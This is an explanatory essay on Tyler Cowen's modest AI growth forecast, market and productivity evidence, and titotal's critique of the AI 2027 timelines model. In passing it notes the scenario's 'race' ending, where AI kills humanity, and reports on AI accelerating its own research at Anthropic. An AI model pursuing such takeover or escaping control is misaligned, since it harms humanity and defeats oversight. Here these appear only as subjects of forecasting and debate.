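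The warning is reasonable, but the record covers only the period since industrialisation. Patel asked what Cowen would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who doubted that growth could ever accelerate. Cowen said he and the farmer would agree that it was going to take a long time. The farmer would have been right for more than three thousand years before growth accelerated. Patel also mentioned China, which grew by about 10 per cent a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Cowen replied that China had started from about $200 a head. A country that poor can copy what richer countries already do, which a country at the frontier can't. Even so, China shows that people and institutions can cope with very fast change.

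### Market prices

Cowen argues that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, asset prices would show it. He told Patel that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal". In July 2025 he conceded that Nvidia's $4 trillion value reflected enthusiasm for AI. But according to TBPN, he noted that most other companies still traded at roughly normal multiples of their earnings.

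Real interest rates are the better test, as Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and both push rates up. A widespread belief that AI was about to kill everyone would also raise rates, because people would have less reason to save. In the standard model, the real rate equals a measure of people's impatience plus a multiple of expected growth, often 1 or 2. If investors came to expect growth of 12 per cent instead of 2, real rates should rise by at least ten percentage points, but they had not risen that much.

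This is good evidence that investors in early 2025 did not expect explosive growth. It gives little support to Cowen's estimate, because half a point of extra growth would move rates by only half a point or a point, and government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move them that much. Markets can also be wrong, especially about something that has never happened before.

Cowen has since challenged people who worry about AI risk to turn their forecasts into investments. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that such people gave him mostly bullish investment advice, and that "buy Nvidia" paid off well. They expect AI to be transformative and possibly fatal, but only the first belief matters much for a portfolio. Their success suggests that investors had underestimated demand for AI chips, though a chip boom is much narrower than a boom in GDP.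 In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) observed that financial markets were reacting strongly to AI news, while output and employment data showed only limited signs of broad change.

### Growth and productivity since the post

The American economy has grown faster lately, though unevenly. In 2025, annualised growth was 0.1 per cent in the first quarter, 4 per cent in the second and 0.2 per cent in the last, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). In 2026, growth was 2.1 per cent in the first quarter, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). It was 2.2 per cent in the second quarter and 4.3 per cent in the third, according to the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

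These figures cannot show whether AI has had the half-point effect on growth that Cowen predicts. The bureau first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 per cent, and its revision was nearly twice the size of that effect. Brown attributes the revision partly to investment in AI infrastructure and software. Cowen's forecast is about the gains from using AI, but building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it productively.

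Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure of those gains:

| Period | Annual growth in US labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 2010s | about 1.5% |
| 2025 (Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate) | about 2.7% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annualised | 3.6% |

The figure for the 2010s comes from EIG, a research group, and the figures for 2026 come from BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies technology, took his estimate as a sign that AI investment had begun to pay off. According to Fortune (2026), he reasoned that each worker must have produced more, because the government had cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing.

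Productivity in the year to the third quarter of 2026 grew about 0.6 points faster than in the 2010s, close to Cowen's guess. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter, and they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

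AI's effect is easier to see in the industries that use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. This pattern follows from Cowen's argument, but a faster take-off would begin the same way.

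Surveys of companies suggest that most are still at an early stage with AI. In one that the economist Nick Bloom presented in February 2026, about 78 per cent of firms used AI in some form, but 91 per cent reported no effect on their productivity over the previous three years (summarised in Princeton 2026). On average, executives thought that AI had raised sales by a total of 0.24 per cent, and they expected another 2.25 per cent over the next three years, or about 0.75 per cent a year. Sales are not GDP, but this rate is much closer to Cowen's half point than to the forecasts of double-digit growth. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and the executives they surveyed perceived larger productivity gains than the measured ones.

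Although Cowen expected AI to raise growth only gradually, in July 2025 he rejected a well-known study in which AI tools made software developers about 19 per cent slower. According to TBPN, he objected that the study covered only 16 people, and that the one with previous experience of AI had become faster.

### Cowen's forecast in 2026

In January 2026, even though the models had improved, Cowen told TBPN that he still expected AI to add half a percentage point to annual growth and thought a full point was possible. He said that government, nonprofits, higher education and much of healthcare made up about half of the economy and were "perpetually sluggish". He expected workers there to use AI to save a little time and take more leisure. Software and other industries that adopted AI quickly would become more efficient, but their share of the economy would shrink as a result.

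*Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Cowen said much the same in a talk in May. He estimated that the slow sectors make up 40 to 50 per cent of GDP and forecast that AI would raise growth from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent. In January he had said that an extra half a percentage point of growth would leave the country in a precarious position, and that he expected several years of roughly 7 per cent inflation. By May he was more optimistic about the national debt, saying that growth of 2.5 per cent would bring it to "a manageable level".

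Half a point looks low compared with the effect of past technologies. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle says broadband added about one point to American growth in the late 1990s. That boost lasted only a few years, whereas Cowen expects his half point to last for decades. Still, it is odd to expect AI to add less at its peak than faster internet did. Coyle also cites three scenarios from Anthropic, with growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 per cent a year, and Cowen's forecast is almost the same as the lowest.

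He also told the May audience that AI "will not bring mass unemployment", though it would change most jobs. He expected lawyers, consultants and financiers to lose status, and people who take the initiative with AI to gain it. Some workers have already lost income to AI. Cowen had told TBPN about a country singer who recorded demos for songwriters, and whose income fell to zero in 2025 when the songwriters switched to AI. Across the whole labour market, Carollo and colleagues find small and mixed effects so far, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers. Unemployment reaches 12 per cent in Anthropic's fastest scenario, so Cowen's optimism about jobs depends partly on whether he is right that growth will be slow.

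## What did Marginal Revolution say against AI 2027, and was it right?

On 3 April 2025, two weeks before Cowen called o3 AGI, a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the next few years of AI. *AI 2027* presents the story as a best guess and predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a reputation as a forecaster. His co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's old essay *What 2026 Looks Like* had turned out to read like a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. OpenAI later hired Kokotajlo, and he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

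In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that can do its programmers' work and then its researchers' work. The AI then speeds up AI progress so much that the company goes from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) in about a year. The story has a "race" ending, in which the AI kills humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control.

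The authors did not think all this would probably happen by the end of 2027. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was their most likely single year when they published, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not) were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median because of possible delays. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 per cent chance. A most-likely story would leave out all three, but if they are independent, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one happens.

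The group also published a timelines forecast, which used a computer simulation to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do all the coding the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Critics attacked the simulation in June.

### Cowen's June post

Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* consists mostly of two excerpts from an essay by titotal, an anonymous computational physicist. In the first, titotal says that the AI 2027 authors picked a very narrow slice of the possible futures and failed to show that it was the right one. In the second, titotal lists seven faults in the simpler of the simulation's two methods. Cowen calls the essay "new and excellent". He says he has argued for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and that he sees the episode as vindication. An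 addendum links to the authors' first reply, which he calls "a not very good non-response".

Cowen had made this demand before. In 2023 he complained on the podcast EconTalk that people worried about AI risk had never produced a formal model of it. The demand is slightly at odds with his February 2025 post on growth, where he said that formal growth models would not give reliable answers about AI. He could reply that people who predict something extreme have more to prove.

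The post's title also overstates what the essay shows. Titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) examines only the predicted date of the superhuman coder. Moving that date to 2035 would neither strengthen nor weaken the argument that a superintelligent AI might kill people.

### The curve that reaches infinity

The simulation relies on METR's measure of time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and sees which ones AI models can complete. A model's time horizon is normally the length of task it completes half the time, but the AI 2027 forecasters required 80 per cent success. They put it at 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumed it would double in the next four and a half months.

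AI 2027 gave a probability of roughly 40 per cent to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before, in this case 10 per cent less. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. An endless run of such doublings takes 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so counting from April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029.

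The starting horizon does not appear in that sum, so changing it makes little difference. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of human work. The table shows how long it takes to get there, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and no extra help from AI:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
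|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work would be useless, but the superexponential curve puts it just eight months behind. Peter Johnson, a Reddit user, tried this starting point in the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035 because many runs used other curves. The authors replied that nobody should apply the curve to "a sloth with an abacus", because they had reasons to expect superexponential growth only from about the present level of ability.

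That is a fair reply about sloths, and titotal agrees that a curve can be useful for a few years even if it later goes to infinity. The more serious problem is the 10 per cent, which nobody had measured. The forecasters chose it without much explanation and treated it as certain, but changing it can move the forecast by more than five years. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the one before, the infinite horizon would arrive in October 2032, compared with early 2027 at 20 per cent.

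### Other curves through the same points

METR had only 11 data points at the time, too few to choose between curves. To show this, titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fit the past data almost equally well, but one predicts an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other predicts a horizon of a few months.

The essay ends with six curves, each with a plausible story behind it. METR's own long-run trend, a doubling about every seven months, reaches Lifland's threshold in 2035. A "new normal" curve, which assumes that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 will continue, reaches it in mid-2029. Another levels off and never reaches it. titotal endorses none of them and says that even the wide spread of dates in AI 2027 severely understates the uncertainty, an objection that also applies to confident forecasts of slow progress.

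There were also plain mistakes. The simulation assumes that AI already speeds up AI research. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that research in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3 to 30 per cent. The authors had widely shared a graph as their prediction, but it did not come from the simulation. The second, more complicated method was supposed to start from an AI research test called RE-Bench, but the code used the authors' own estimates instead of the curve they had fitted to the test results.

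### What the authors conceded

Lifland answered the same day, for himself and Kokotajlo. He thanked titotal, offered a $500 reward, and agreed that the graph was misleading and that one argument for superexponential growth was wrong. He defended using judgement where there was no data. An updated model, which he had finished before the essay appeared, gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, with a 25 to 40 per cent chance of one by the end of 2027.

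"Non-response" is an unfair description of a reply with that many specific answers. But Lifland also wrote that he had not looked closely at the section on AI speeding up research and probably would not get to it. That section contained the most important bug. AI Futures Project's longer reply in December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, says that fixing the bug moved the median by nine months. That fix, corrections from Johnson and some of the project's own corrections together moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to 30.

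They kept the superexponential curve and now think they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at everything could do a task of any length, where length means how long the task takes a person. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a decent reason to expect the curve to bend at some point, but it doesn't show whether the bend comes at tasks of an hour or of a decade, and the forecast depends on that.

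By August 2026, AI Futures Project had largely come to share titotal's view of the method. It wrote in a quarterly update that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon a superhuman coder needs and different superexponential curves give vastly different dates.

### Was this peer review?

Zvi Mowshowitz thought Cowen had drawn the wrong lesson. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. Within three months, AI 2027's authors had published their code, a stranger had found errors in it, and they had paid him and started to fix them. Mowshowitz considers traditional peer review completely broken. He also points out that this kind of checking would discredit most claims about the future of AI, because the people making them would soon have to admit they had made up the numbers.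 Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point of extra growth is an example, though he said it was a guess.

The best answer to Mowshowitz is that the review came too late, and only because AI 2027 had drawn a large audience. Almost a million people visited its site in the first few weeks. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast, but read its code after a video about it got millions of views. A forecast with the same bugs and fewer readers might never have been reviewed. Journals at least try to check a paper before the public sees it, whether or not many people will read it.

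A journal might not have done better. Hundreds of people commented on drafts of AI 2027, though some saw only parts, and the bug remained. Referees rarely run an author's code either. The errors could be found because the forecast was a formal model with public code, so the episode supports Cowen's call for formal modelling much more than his call for traditional peer review.

People also disagree about whether to use a model this uncertain at all. titotal objected most to people basing "life decisions" on it. Lifland answers that some decisions involve a forecast whether or not anyone writes it down. A student who starts law school, for example, is betting that AI will not make the degree worthless within a few years. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts most of titotal's criticisms and still defends using such models. But a commenter on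 the essay pointed out that a bad model can be worse than none, and gave the example of Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. I agree with titotal's advice, which Lifland says he broadly shares, to prefer plans that work out tolerably whether AI arrives early or late.

### Does slow diffusion matter here?

Cowen expects gradual change mainly because organisations adopt technology slowly. That barely applies to the first half of the scenario, where OpenBrain's AI does its most important work inside OpenBrain, which does not have to wait for hospitals or universities to learn to use it. The policy writer Anton Leicht made a similar argument to Cowen's in spring 2025, and AI 2027's authors replied that the fast phase would happen behind closed doors. Leicht had anticipated this reply, and thinks that AI companies need successful products to keep attracting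 the enormous investment they depend on. The authors say that demonstrations to investors would be enough to sustain funding for a year, and mention Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $30 billion that had never made a product.

Bottlenecks are a better objection than diffusion because AI companies face them too. Steve Newman, another critic, relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much one slow step limits a whole process. If AI makes 95 per cent of research instantaneous and the remaining 5 per cent takes as long as before, research becomes only 20 times faster. The scenario requires a peak speed-up of about 250 times. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that once AI is better than the best researchers at everything, no step has to wait for a person. He conceded that the computing power for experiments could still be a serious limit. He hoped that better-chosen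 experiments would get a hundred times more out of it, but nobody has shown that they would.

Cowen's argument is much stronger against the next part of the scenario, in which AI automates the whole economy in a year or two. Automation on that scale would need factories, permits and customers. So he could be right about economic growth even if AI 2027 is right about what happens inside the AI labs.

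### The forecast against events

The AI Futures Project has graded its own AI 2027 predictions twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. The story predicted a score of 85 per cent on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By August 2026 the project's estimate was 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. The project admitted that China had not pooled its AI projects, and that AI had not risen among the public's concerns, as predicted. Grading one's own forecasts leaves a lot of room for judgement, but most of these predictions were specific enough for others to check.

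Their expected dates moved later and then earlier. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, they moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

Time horizons have grown quickly too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that they now double about every 3.6 months. The horizon at 50 per cent success was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. Over those twenty months, the old seven-month doubling would have given about 7 hours, a steady doubling every four and a half months 22, and the superexponential curve, in which each doubling is 10 per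 cent shorter than the last, 48. Titotal's "new normal" curve would have given about 52 hours, based on the doubling time of about 3.5 months that METR had measured for 2024 and 2025. The 27 hours is far above the old trend but well below these last two curves. The steady doubling every four and a half months comes closest, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

The strongest evidence for the scenario came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure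 for models from all developers together is 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

The AI 2027 scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, so this speedup matters more than any benchmark. It is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. titotal could critique the 2025 model in detail because all of it was public, but outside critics can't do the same with the redacted evidence.

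Five days later the authors revised their forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They calculate from METR's figures that AI progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. They all now expect that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They cite the METR assessment as the biggest reason.

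The forecast therefore looks much better than it did when Cowen wrote his post, although the story's superhuman coder is not due until March 2027, but the method looks worse. In August the authors were somewhat reassured that three ways of estimating the date, including their new ones, gave similar answers. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues found that even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4 per cent. titotal was right that such models deserve little trust, but this time the model underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.
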